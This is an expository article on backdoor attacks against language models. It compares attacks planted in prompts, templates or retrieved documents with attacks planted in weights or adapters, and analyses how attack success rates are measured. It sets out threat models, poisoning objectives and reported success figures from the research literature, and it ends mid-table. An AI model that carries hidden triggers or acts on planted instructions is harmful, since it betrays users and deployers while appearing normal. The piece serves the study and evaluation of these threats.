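# Backdoor attacks on large language models: frozen weights versus trojaned weights, and how attack success differs

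## What a backdoor is, and what each kind of attacker can change

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its context, all the text it is given when it answers. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker has planted in the weights or the context. The system works as users expect on ordinary input, but when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a style of writing, it produces the target behaviour, an output or action that the attacker chose in advance.

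BadNets (Gu and colleagues, 2017) was the first backdoor poisoning attack, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST. BadNets put a small patch on some of an image classifier's training images and changed their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Research on text also assumed that the attacker could interfere with training. According to *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023), a review of the field, most studies gave the attacker full access to the training samples and control of the training procedure, and left the victim only a held-out dataset for testing the result. LLMs weakened the assumption that a backdoor has to come in through training, because they take instructions and examples from the prompt, and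 an attacker can write the backdoor's rule there without changing any weights.

### One backdoor, built in two ways

Suppose a classifier labels product reviews "positive" or "negative", and an attacker wants it to answer "positive" whenever a review contains a certain code word, however negative the rest of the review is. The code word is the trigger, and the answer "positive" is the target behaviour.

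One way to build this uses in-context learning, an LLM's ability to pick up a task from worked examples in its prompt. An application writes an instruction, then a few reviews with their correct labels (the demonstrations), then a new review for the model to label by following the pattern. The model's parameters don't change, and it doesn't retain what it learned once the prompt is gone. An attacker who can edit the demonstrations adds the code word to some of them and labels those "positive" even where the review is negative. The other demonstrations keep their correct labels, so the model can still learn from them how to label ordinary reviews.

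In symbols, let x be the new review, y its correct answer, f the model and θ (theta) the full set of trained parameters. The context C holds the instruction and the demonstrations. A clean system that works well computes

f(C, x; θ) = y

The attacker replaces C with a poisoned context C′ so that

f(C′, x; θ) = y  and  f(C′, x ⊕ t; θ) = z

Here t is the trigger, x ⊕ t is the review with the trigger inserted, and z is the target answer, "positive". θ is the same in all three expressions. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) formalize this setting in much the same way in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, with a fixed θ, a poisoned input and no training step.

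The other way goes through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on examples of a particular task. The attacker slips reviews with the code word, labelled "positive", into the fine-tuning set. Training then looks for parameters that make a sum of two losses small, a loss being a number that grows as the model's answers depart from the answers in the training set:

θ′ = arg min over θ of { Clean(θ) + λ · Backdoor(θ) }

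Clean(θ) = average of ℓ(f(x; θ), y) over the honest reviews

Backdoor(θ) = average of ℓ(f(x ⊕ t; θ), z) over the poisoned reviews

The expression "arg min over θ" means the parameter values that minimize the sum in braces, and θ′ is the resulting poisoned set of parameters. The symbol ℓ denotes the loss on a single example, and the positive number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the backdoor relative to the ordinary task. The formula omits C because the model no longer needs demonstrations to supply the rule.

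Zhao and colleagues write the sum without λ, as do Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *BadTemplate*, which amounts to setting it to one. Keeping λ helps distinguish an attacker who runs the training, and can pick any value, from one who only supplies data. In the second case, the victim's training run minimises the loss, and the share of poisoned examples determines λ. If that share is p, the average loss over the whole set is (1 − p) · Clean + p · Backdoor, and dividing by 1 − p gives λ = p / (1 − p). Poisoning 1% of the data therefore gives the backdoor a weight of about 0.01. So small a weight can be enough because the trigger hardly ever occurs in honest reviews, so a model can fit both terms with little conflict between them.

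In *On Trojans in Refined Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) built a classifier much like this one. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model, on 6,920 short movie reviews, after adding a trigger phrase to 181 of the 3,610 positive ones. With the trigger at the end of the text, the model called 99.2% of negative reviews positive, compared with 9.9% for a model fine-tuned without poison. Accuracy on clean reviews was 90.6% with the poison and 90.7% without it. When the trigger was placed at random positions in both training and testing, the share of negative reviews called positive fell to 63.8%.

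Raghuram and colleagues' main attack differs from the formula because it is "clean-label", meaning that it changes no labels. The model sees the trigger only with reviews that really are positive, and carries the association over to negative ones. For the "dirty-label" version, which flips labels as the formula assumes, they poisoned only 0.2% to 0.5% of the negative reviews. FLAN-T5-small is much smaller than the models now in use, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but are a poor guide to the rate on a current system.

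An attack through the demonstrations is a frozen-model attack, because it leaves every trained parameter unchanged, while an attack through fine-tuning is a trojaned-model attack. Both can share the same objective, the sum of clean loss and weighted backdoor loss, with θ fixed and C′ varying in the frozen case. A poisoned context affects only the prompts that contain it, and it relies on the model's existing tendency to follow text. Poisoned parameters remain in the model wherever it is used, including on prompts the attacker has never seen.

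In the threat model of *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), the attacker starts from pre-trained parameters and produces new ones. The backdoor must work under all reasonable prompts, and the model must perform no worse on other tasks. The victim uses the model through in-context learning, but the attack changes θ, so it is a trojaned-model attack despite the paper's title.

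### Who can change what

An attack has an injection phase, when the attacker plants the rule, and an activation phase, when a triggered input arrives. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) makes this distinction and lists three levels of attacker access: a small fraction of the training data, the parameters, or only the inputs at the time of use. It defines injection as a change to training that yields compromised parameters, which does not fit the third level. For a prompt attack, injection has to mean adding the attacker's text to the prompt.

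Different people may carry out the two phases. *ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes triggers set off by the attacker from those set off by an unsuspecting user, such as a common word that makes the model produce propaganda. Raghuram and colleagues likewise recommend short, common phrases for an attacker who relies on accidental triggering. The NIST glossary, however, requires a trojan's trigger to be rare in normal operation, so that it neither harms ordinary performance nor makes users suspicious. Rarity is better treated as a choice the attacker makes, since a common trigger reaches more people but also gives them more chances to notice it.

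Vassilev and colleagues name four capabilities for attacks on generative models: query access (sending input), resource control (control over documents and web pages that the model will read), training data control, and model control (control over the parameters). For predictive models, they add control of the source code. The table below divides these capabilities a little more finely. In the table, "system prompt" means the developer's standing instructions, which normally come before the user's text.

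| What the attacker changes | Who could hold that power | What exposes the victim | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Anyone with an account; the author of a prompt that other people copy | Using a service or a local model with the attacker's text in the prompt | Frozen |
| System prompt | The application's developer; an insider or intruder at the host; the seller of a customised chatbot | Using a service | Frozen |
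| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can edit a page or file that the system will read | Using a service, or running a system, that looks up outside text | Frozen |
| Training data | Data suppliers; crowd workers; buyers of web domains to which a dataset points | Training on outside data, or using a model whose developer did | Trojaned |
| Training procedure | An insider; a contractor or cloud firm that does the training; the author of a code library | Outsourcing the training, or running outside training code | Trojaned |
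| Adapter | Anyone who publishes on a model hub | Downloading the adapter and attaching it to a clean model | Trojaned |
| Weights | A publisher or repackager of models; an insider with access to stored copies | Downloading a model, or using a service built on one | Trojaned |

The row on retrieved documents refers to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds passages relevant to the user's question in a document store and adds them to the LLM's context. This lets a company update what its chatbot knows without retraining, but it also gives outsiders a way to attack the LLM. Because LLMs receive data and instructions through the same channel, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, a sentence in a retrieved passage can work as a command.

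Attackers also differ in how much of the training data they control. Raghuram and colleagues distinguish crowd workers who write the instructions, workers who supply the reviews, and workers who supply only the answers. A worker who can add an instruction but not change the answer is limited to clean-label attacks, which generally need more poisoned examples. A worker who supplies only answers can only mislabel examples, while an insider at the training firm can change any of these parts of the data.

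An attacker's knowledge of a model is separate from the attacker's ability to change it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by entry point, phase and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can only send input and watch the output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, θ, so an attacker can study them on a private copy but may have no way to alter the copy the victim runs. An attack under these conditions is a frozen-model attack with white-box knowledge.

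### What "frozen" means

The word "frozen" causes trouble because it has an established use inside training. Full fine-tuning of a large model is expensive, so many developers use parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The best-known method is LoRA. Where the model has a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves W alone and learns two thin matrices, A with d rows and r columns, and B with r rows and k columns:

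W′ = W + AB

The rank r is far smaller than d or k. If d and k are 4,096 and r is 8, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Zhao and colleagues write the poisoned version as the same minimisation as before, but over the adapter's parameters φ (phi), with θ fixed.

A paper on such an attack can truthfully call the base model frozen, but it is still a trojaned-model attack because the rule sits in trained numbers that help compute every answer. In LoRA, for example, the product AB can be added into W once and the result stored as an ordinary weight matrix, which behaves the same without a separate adapter. The backdoor also reaches victims the same way poisoned weights do. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) notes that users often download adapters from public repositories without realising that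 they may contain a backdoor. A backdoor planted through prompt-tuning, another PEFT method, also counts as a trojaned-model attack, because the "prompt" is a list of trained numbers that no one can read as text.

### Cases on the border

Some attacks resemble tampering with the model but leave θ unchanged. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies one. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact sequence of text pieces that a model expects, and a widely used file format packs it together with the weights. The attacker downloads such a file, replaces the template with one that adds a hidden instruction when the user's message contains the trigger, and republishes the file. If the original package is (θ, T), where T is the template, the victim receives (θ, T′).

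The template attack is a frozen-model attack because it leaves the parameters unchanged and works through text in the context. To the victim, it resembles a trojaned model because it arrives with a download and persists each time the model restarts. Fogel and colleagues compare it with training-time poisoning on eight properties that an attacker would want. The two differ on three: the template attack needs no access to training, leaves the weights unmodified, and costs little. Fogel and colleagues conclude that no traditional access requirement remains, but this is true only if one ignores the need to get somebody to choose the attacker's copy of the file. A publisher of poisoned weights has the same need.

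An attacker can do something similar with the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) describes tampering with it so that the published model matches a normal one in structure and parameters. Liu and colleagues cite work that backdoors the search component of a retrieval system without changing the stored documents. This component is often itself a trained model, so the attack can trojan the search model while leaving the LLM's weights frozen. Whether it counts as a frozen-weights or a trojaned-weights attack then depends on which model is considered the victim.

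Activation steering, in which an attacker adds a chosen vector to the model's internal activations while it runs, is the closest to the boundary between frozen-weight and trojaned-weight attacks. It leaves the stored weights unchanged, but an attacker can't do it through prompts alone. It requires control of the software that runs the model, and an attacker with that control could usually have changed the weights as well. Adding a constant vector at one layer has the same effect as changing a bias, which is itself a parameter in many models, so steering sometimes differs from weight editing only in where the attacker stores the vector.

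### The names in use

Researchers have not agreed on names for the two settings. Wang and colleagues distinguish training-time backdoors from testing-time ones, which they also call training-free. Zhao and colleagues sort attacks into full-parameter fine-tuning, parameter-efficient fine-tuning and no fine-tuning. Villa and colleagues separate data-based from prompt-based attacks. Raghuram and colleagues call attacks that need no fine-tuning "prompt Trojans".

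The boundaries between categories differ, as well as the labels. Liu and colleagues classify weight editing as an inference-time threat, alongside poisoned demonstrations and poisoned documents, because the attacker starts with a clean model. But editing changes the weights θ, so it is a trojaned-model attack. "Inference-time" in their survey therefore does not always mean that the weights are unchanged.

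Some definitions of a backdoor exclude attacks on frozen models. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) defines a backdoor as a malicious modification of the network, and *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) limits its classification to training-time white-box attacks. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) uses the term more broadly, including in-context learning among the places where a backdoor can enter, along with pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. This broader definition makes it possible to compare how well backdoors work when they are planted through a prompt and when they are planted by changing the network.

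### Dormancy, jailbreaks and prompt injection

The wider usage of "backdoor" needs to be limited to attacks that stay dormant until triggered, or every hostile prompt would count as one. A backdoor has a planted part and a trigger, and the planted part alone should not change the model's ordinary behaviour. Zhao and colleagues include this condition in their description of the attack, saying that the backdoor remains dormant without the trigger.

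Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user that gets around restrictions on the model's output, such as its refusals. An ordinary jailbreak doesn't rely on anything planted beforehand. They describe prompt injection as an attack that exploits the way untrusted text is combined with a prompt from a more trusted party. It is indirect when the text arrives through a document or web page. An ordinary injected instruction takes effect as soon as the model reads and follows it, without any further signal.

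Two checks distinguish a backdoor from other attacks. The first is to remove the trigger but leave the attacker's material in place. If the review classifier still labels every review "positive", the attacker has broken it or given it a standing instruction, and there is no backdoor. The second is to present the trigger to a system the attacker has not tampered with. If that system gives the target answer just as often, the trigger works as an attack on its own and the planted material contributes nothing.

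The categories still overlap. A hidden instruction to answer "positive" if the code word appears is a prompt injection because of how it reaches the model, and a backdoor because of how the model then behaves. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds "a huge overlap" between the two. Vassilev and colleagues avoid this overlap by placing backdoor poisoning in the training stage, so such an instruction counts only as prompt injection. They also describe a trained backdoor whose target behaviour is a jailbreak, in which data poisoning teaches the model to give forbidden answers to any request containing a certain word.

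It is harder to say whether a poisoned document in a retrieval store is a backdoor, because the answer depends on what counts as a trigger. A false passage about one company has no effect until somebody asks about that company. If the topic of the question counts as the trigger, this is a backdoor, even though the user has added nothing unusual to the input. If a trigger has to be a pattern that can accompany many different questions, the passage is closer to what Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning, which changes the output on a few chosen inputs. Studies of retrieval attacks differ on this point, so their success rates can be compared only after checking which kind of trigger each study uses.

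How reliably a backdoor stays dormant depends on what detects the trigger. In the template attack of Fogel and colleagues, an ordinary program searches the message for the trigger phrase. If the phrase is absent, the model receives exactly the prompt it would have received from the clean template. Wang and colleagues instead put the whole conditional instruction in the system prompt of every conversation and rely on the model to determine whether the condition holds. If the model wrongly concludes that it does, it will give the target answer to an innocent review. Poisoned demonstrations and poisoned weights carry the same risk, because the model has only learned an association and may extend it to words that resemble the trigger.

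## What an attack success rate counts

Raghuram and colleagues' poisoned classifier classified 99.2% of negative reviews as positive when the trigger phrase was present. That percentage is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test cases in which the target behaviour occurs. Two attacks with an ASR of 90% can differ greatly in strength, because the experimenter chooses the test inputs, the output that counts as success, and the rest of the model's context.

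For N test inputs x₁ to x_N, the formula is

ASR = (1/N) · Σ H( f(C, xᵢ ⊕ t; θ) )

The sum runs over the test inputs, and H is 1 if the output is a hit and 0 if it isn't. When the target behaviour is a label, the output is a hit if it equals the target z. *A Comprehensive Overview of Backdoor Attacks in Large Language Models* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) gives H in this form.

A test of a frozen-model attack replaces the context C with the poisoned context C′, so the model receives both the trigger and the attacker's text. A test of a trojaned-model attack replaces the parameters θ with the poisoned parameters θ′, keeps an ordinary context and adds only the trigger. In both tests, experimenters usually assume that the attacker has already planted the poisoned text or parameters. For example, suppose a search component retrieves a poisoned document for 60% of triggered questions, and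 the model gives the target answer to 90% of those questions and to no others. Pasting the document into every prompt will give an ASR of 90%, while running the whole system will give 54%.

### Which inputs enter the denominator

A positive review gets the answer "positive" from a good classifier whether or not the trigger works. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) keeps such inputs out of the count by defining the ASR as a conditional probability, where y is the correct label:

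ASR = Pr[ f(x ⊕ t) = z | y ≠ z ]

*Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), which attacks frozen models through their demonstrations, also counts only inputs outside the target class. *Last One Standing* (2023), which compares in-context learning with prompt tuning and LoRA, inserts the trigger into every input in the clean test set, so it also counts inputs that already belong to the target class.

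Counting inputs that already belong to the target class changes the attack success rate (ASR) most when the attack fails. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs in two equal classes, a model that is 90% accurate in each, and a trigger that does nothing. The model correctly gives the target label to 450 of the 500 inputs in the target class, and mistakenly gives it to 50 of the other 500. If all inputs count, the ASR is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. If the target class is left out, the ASR is 50 out of 500, or 10%.

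If a test set has four classes of 250 inputs each, and the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong labels, the model correctly labels 225 inputs in the target class. It mislabels 75 of the other 750 inputs and gives 25 of those the target label. The ASR is then 25% over all inputs and 3.3% when inputs from the target class are excluded.

| Number of equal classes | ASR of a useless trigger, all inputs counted | ASR of a useless trigger, target class left out |
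|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | 25% | 3.3% |
| 14 | 7.1% | 0.8% |
| k, with accuracy a | 1/k | (1 − a)/(k − 1) |

In the all-inputs column, a useless trigger scores 1/k whatever the classifier's accuracy, because the target class contributes a/k and mistakes on the other classes contribute (1 − a)/k. Some published scores are at this chance level. Counting all inputs also inflates the scores of attacks that partly work. With two equal classes, a triggered model that labels every target-class input and 80% of the other inputs as the target has an all-inputs ASR of 90%.

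In *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark by Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), four unattacked chat models had ASRs between 51% and 57% on a sentiment classification task with a trigger present. After data poisoning, the average ASRs were between 96% and 99%. Starting scores close to 50% are expected from a two-class test that counts all inputs, but guessing would also produce them. Either way, poisoning raised the ASR by roughly 40 to 47 points.

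### What counts as a hit

A hit is easiest to check when the target is an exact label. For other targets, the experimenter may look for a fixed string, such as a refusal message, or for a property of the text, such as its language. One backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) is meant to make a model switch from English to German. If the target is a harmful answer, a person or another model has to judge each output. For an agent, the hit may be an action completed during a run.

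The choice of target can change the ASR a great deal, so a single ASR for an attack can hide large differences. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with one type of trigger for four targets. The ASR was 98.8% for misclassified sentiment, 82.8% for harmful answers, 54.9% for the refusal message and 5.1% for text with a slanted sentiment.

Judges add errors of their own. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show how these errors move the ASR of a jailbreak:

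Expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on one system, and 90% and 30% on the other. It is 80% accurate on both, but the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. Their analysis covers only attacks through prompts, but the arithmetic holds for any judged output. This matters when comparing ASRs with those of trojaned models, because fine-tuning can change how a model writes and therefore how often a judge misclassifies its output.

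The number of tries also affects the score. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which a jailbreak that varies the model's sampling settings scored 89% and one that appends a string found by search scored 31%. The first method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the one a scoring model rated highest, while the second used only one response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

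### The planted step and the final answer

Some attacks try to change the reasoning that leads to the model's answer. *BadChain*, by Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), is a frozen-model attack that adds an extra reasoning step to some of the demonstrations. In arithmetic problems, the step multiplies the correct result by 2.1. *BadChain* reports one rate, "ASR", for the planted step and another, "ASRt", for the final target answer.

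*BadChain* defines ASR by mentioning both the step and the target response, which could mean that both must occur or that either is enough. The scores fit neither reading. ASR is usually higher than ASRt, so it can't require the target answer, and in some cases ASR is zero while ASRt is above 20%, so the target answer alone can't be enough. For the BadChain attack itself, the most sensible reading is that ASR measures how often the planted step appears.

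The gap between the two rates depends on the model's ability, because a model has to solve the problem before it can multiply the right result by 2.1. With the attack's phrase trigger, Llama 2 produced the planted step for 89.1% of problems in MATH, a set of hard mathematics questions, but reached the target answer for only 6.7%. With a non-word trigger on the easier problems of GSM8K, GPT-4's rates were 97.0% and 89.0%. If adding the step and solving the problem were independent, ASRt would be close to ASR times clean accuracy. For GPT-4 that product is 88%, close to the 89.0% Xiang and colleagues observed. For Llama 2 it is 21%, about three times the observed rate, so the model solved fewer problems when the trigger was present or often failed to carry out the extra step correctly.

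On true-or-false questions, a model can give the target answer without any backdoor. The target on the StrategyQA dataset is the opposite of the correct answer, so every ordinary mistake matches the target. An older demonstration attack that Xiang and colleagues use for comparison had an ASR of 0.0% and an ASRt of 31.9% on this dataset with GPT-3.5. The same model answered 26.5% of the questions wrongly with an unpoisoned prompt, so ordinary mistakes account for most of the apparent success.

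The step rate is useful for checking whether the model picked up the rule. ASRt is the closer match to a trojaned classifier's ASR, which counts final labels.

### The no-attack baseline

StrategyQA shows why an attack success rate (ASR) needs a no-attack baseline, which is the ASR of the same trigger on a model with neither poisoned weights nor poisoned context. The baseline for Raghuram and colleagues' classifier was 9.9%, so the poison accounted for 89.3 points of the 99.2% ASR.

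With some other triggers, poisoning accounts for much less of the attack success rate. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained small text classifiers on clean and on poisoned data and tested both on the same triggered sentences. When the trigger was a style, such as poetry or biblical prose, the clean models gave the target label to between 79% and 91% of the rewritten sentences, and the poisoned models to between 90% and 98%. When the trigger was an inserted word, the clean models scored 8% to 9% and the poisoned models 100%.

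Shen and colleagues found two causes for the high baselines. Rewriting a sentence can make it so unlike the training data that the classifier fails on it, and a test for such unusual text flagged 21.1% of one set of movie reviews rewritten as poetry. Rewriting can also change the meaning, so that the target label becomes the correct one. They proposed reporting the attack success rate difference:

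ASRD = | ASR(poisoned model) − ASR(clean model) |

The absolute value is an odd choice, since it gives a positive score to poisoning that makes the trigger less effective. A signed difference avoids this. The difference also can't exceed the gap between the clean model's ASR and 100%. For one classifier (ALBERT, with movie reviews in biblical style), the ASR rose from 80.0% to 97.8%, which is only 17.8 points but 89% of the possible increase. For another (BERT, with hate-speech data in the style of song lyrics), it rose from 90.8% to 90.9%, and the poison had almost no effect. Reporting both ASRs distinguishes these cases better than reporting the difference alone.

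With LLMs, the experimenter also has to decide which clean model to use as the baseline. Before any poisoning, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 83.2% of triggered requests in Li and colleagues' benchmark. One kind of poisoning raised this by 6.6 points, to 89.8%. But the poisoned model complied with only 57.9% of requests without the trigger, so adding the trigger raised compliance by 31.9 points. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model more cautious except when the trigger was present. Li and colleagues report only one baseline row per model for five attacks with different triggers, so the baseline is approximate.

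A model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison would separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the backdoor. Shen and colleagues use one, as do Hughes, Xing and colleagues in a LessWrong forum post on defences against data poisoning. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) includes an adapter trained with no poisoned examples, which scored 1.7%.

### Four cells for a poisoned context

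In a frozen-model attack, the context and the trigger can vary separately, which gives four conditions. The percentages below are invented, and each is the share of inputs from outside the target class for which the model gives the target answer.

| | No trigger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean context | 10% (ordinary errors) | 12% (no-attack baseline) |
| Poisoned context | 40% (false trigger rate) | 85% (ASR) |

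Subtracting the baseline from the ASR gives 73 points, which looks like a strong backdoor. But the poisoned context raises the rate from 10% to 40% even without the trigger, so part of the gain is a general push towards the target. The part that requires both the trigger and the poisoned context is

(85 − 40) − (12 − 10) = 43 points

The two checks for a backdoor are to remove the trigger and to try the trigger on an untouched system. The false trigger rate gives the result of the first check, and the no-attack baseline gives the result of the second. Xiang and colleagues don't report the baseline. For unpoisoned prompts, they report accuracy but not ASR or ASRt.

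The clean context should also match the poisoned one in everything except the poison. On a task of joining the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 had a clean accuracy of 74.5% with unpoisoned demonstrations that included reasoning steps. Clean accuracy fell to 0.5% under a comparison attack whose demonstrations had no reasoning steps, but was 74.4% under the version that kept them, so the missing steps explain the drop, not the poisoned labels.

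### Clean accuracy and false triggers

A classifier that answers "positive" to everything has an ASR of 100%. Its clean accuracy on a balanced two-class test is 50%, which reveals the failure. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger while the attack is in place. It is informative only when compared with the accuracy of the unattacked system.

A single benchmark may miss the damage a backdoor does to a model. Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with clean fine-tunes and found almost no change in accuracy on three common benchmarks. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, the change ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points.

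Clean accuracy can also stay high when the backdoor fires on ordinary inputs, so reports need to include the false trigger rate as well. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoored tool-using models on 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 ordinary ones. The ASR was above 94% in every configuration. Backdoors with one-word triggers fired on 0.8% to 1.2% of ordinary queries, and those with two-word triggers fired on 0.2% to 0.3%.

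Even rates this small matter, because ordinary queries far outnumber triggered ones. If 100 out of a million queries contain the trigger, an ASR of 95% produces 95 intended activations, and a false trigger rate of 1% produces about 10,000 accidental ones. A user or developer would probably notice the accidental activations first. Even at a false trigger rate of 0.1%, accidental activations would outnumber intended ones by about ten to one.

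The false trigger rate depends on which untriggered inputs the experimenter tries. Most of the models Hughes and colleagues tested showed no backdoor behavior on harmful requests without a trigger. But when the researchers tried appending thousands of other tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), many also made the backdoored models comply. On Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked around the middle of the candidates. Testing only plain requests would have missed this, so a useful test also includes odd tokens and near-copies of the trigger.

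### What the average covers

An ASR for a frozen-model attack is specific to the prompt wording, the choice and order of demonstrations, the sampling setting and the model version. The version matters because a provider can replace a hosted model even when the attacker's text stays the same. To choose the share of poisoned demonstrations, Xiang and colleagues ran 20 evaluations at each setting, each with 20 randomly chosen questions. These runs show how much the score varies between questions, but not how it would change if the demonstrations were reordered.

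For a trojaned-model attack, the experimenter has to repeat the training. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019), an early study on an older kind of network, averaged five repetitions of each setting and tested each trigger on 300 cases. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a single random seed determines which examples are poisoned, the adapter's starting values and the order of the training data. With one seed, the ASR jumped from 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples to 100% with 25. The paper points out that one seed can't show whether the jump is real or whether the ASR rises smoothly but varies a lot between runs, and then runs a finer sweep with several seeds.

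*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), which tested models that describe computer code, found an ASR of zero when 0.01% of the training data was poisoned. At 0.1%, the ASR passed 80% in most experiments, although one combination of model and trigger reached only 9.4%. Above 0.5%, it exceeded 95% in every experiment. When ASR rises this steeply, averaging it over poisoning rates would be misleading, because the mean depends mainly on which rates the experimenter tested.

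Which ASR figure matters depends on the threat model. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) assumes an attacker who produces the finished model and chooses the poisoning rate, learning rate and number of training passes. Such an attacker can train several checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and publish the best, so the highest ASR is a fair measure of the danger. An attacker who only supplies poisoned data gets only the victim's single training run, so the mean and spread over seeds matter more. Similarly, an attacker who writes the whole system prompt can keep the best order of demonstrations, but one who controls a single demonstration can't.

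When the victim uses a trojaned model through in-context learning, the attack success rate varies with both the training run and the victim's prompt. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, the attacker doesn't know the prompt's format, label words or examples. A full test would therefore cover several training runs and, for each, several prompts with which the model performs the task well when the trigger is absent.

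Even with all of this fixed, a small test leaves considerable uncertainty. Suppose an attack succeeds in 90 of 100 cases. The familiar textbook interval relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against with fewer than a few hundred cases. The Wilson interval is a better choice for a small sample. With p the observed rate, n the number of cases and q = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

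[ p + q²/2n ± q · √( p(1 − p)/n + q²/4n² ) ] / (1 + q²/n)

If an attack succeeds in 90 of 100 test cases, the 95% Wilson interval for its attack success rate (ASR) runs from 82.6% to 94.5%, so a rival attack's observed ASR of 85% falls inside it. The calculation treats the cases as independent draws and covers only the chance involved in choosing them. Testing the same checkpoint on another thousand reviews would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't show how a model trained with a different seed would behave.

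## Triggers found by search and triggers planted in training: a 2022 comparison

Some text pushes a model towards a wrong answer even when no one has tampered with the model, so a no-attack baseline can be high. An attacker can also search for such text. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared an attacker who does this with one who plants triggers during pretraining, and tested both against the same kind of victim model.

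### The two objectives

Both attackers start from a masked language model, which learns by filling in words hidden from a sentence. A victim later turns it into a classifier by prompt-based fine-tuning. To judge film reviews, for example, the victim adds a template with a gap ("It was a ___ movie") to each review and trains the model to fill the gap with "good" or "bad". Unlike in-context learning, this training updates the weights. The attackers have only the pretrained model and some plain text, and don't know the victim's task, data or finished classifier.

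The planting attacker continues the pretraining and publishes the result. Since the victim's labels are unknown, the attacker can't train the model to give one of them. Instead, the attacker picks a target vector vᵢ for each trigger tᵢ, and trains the model to compute that vector at the gap whenever the trigger appears:

θ′ = arg min over θ of { MaskedWord(θ) + Backdoor(θ) }

Backdoor(θ) = average of ‖ h(x, tᵢ; θ) − vᵢ ‖ over the sentences x and the triggers tᵢ

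MaskedWord is the ordinary pretraining loss, h is the vector the model computes at the masked position, and the bars denote distance. The full loss is the usual sum of clean and backdoor losses, with λ set to one. Xu and colleagues used six rare tokens as triggers and trained for one pass over 30,000 sentences.

During fine-tuning, the victim's classifier learns which vectors at the gap mean "good" and which mean "bad", so the attacker doesn't control which label each planted vector gets. To make it likely that the triggers cover more than one label, Xu and colleagues chose six vectors that are all either opposite or at right angles to one another.

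The searching attacker leaves θ alone and varies only the trigger:

t* = arg min over t of the average of log p(y | x, t; θ)

Here y is the hidden word and p is the probability the model assigns to it. A good trigger makes the model bad at guessing hidden words in general text, and the attacker hopes it will also mislead classifiers built on that model. The formula contains no target answer, since it only pushes the model away from the right word.

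The search is a frozen-model attack in the sense that the attacker changes no parameters, although the victim later trains the model. But it doesn't create a backdoor, because the trigger works on a system that nobody has tampered with. Xu and colleagues therefore call the result an adversarial trigger.

### How success was measured

Xu and colleagues mainly attacked classifiers built on RoBERTa-large, a masked language model released in 2019. They fine-tuned the classifiers on six datasets with 16 labelled examples per class, or 64 for the harder tasks of detecting fake reviews and fake news. They averaged the results over four templates.

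In the 2022 comparison, attack success rate (ASR) is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attacker can turn into errors with at least one trigger from a set. By this definition, the ASR without a trigger is always zero, so random words served as the baseline. The definition also explains why an attacker who plants triggers in training needs several of them. A trigger that always produces "bad" can't cause an error on a bad review, so its ASR on a balanced two-class test can reach only about 50%. Two triggers that reliably produce different labels can together reach 100%.

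The table gives the results from *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability* in percent. The searched triggers are five tokens long and come from the version that uses one set of triggers for templates with the gap before the text and another for templates with the gap after it. The random triggers are five words long.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, clean model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | ASR, planted | ASR, searched | ASR, random words |
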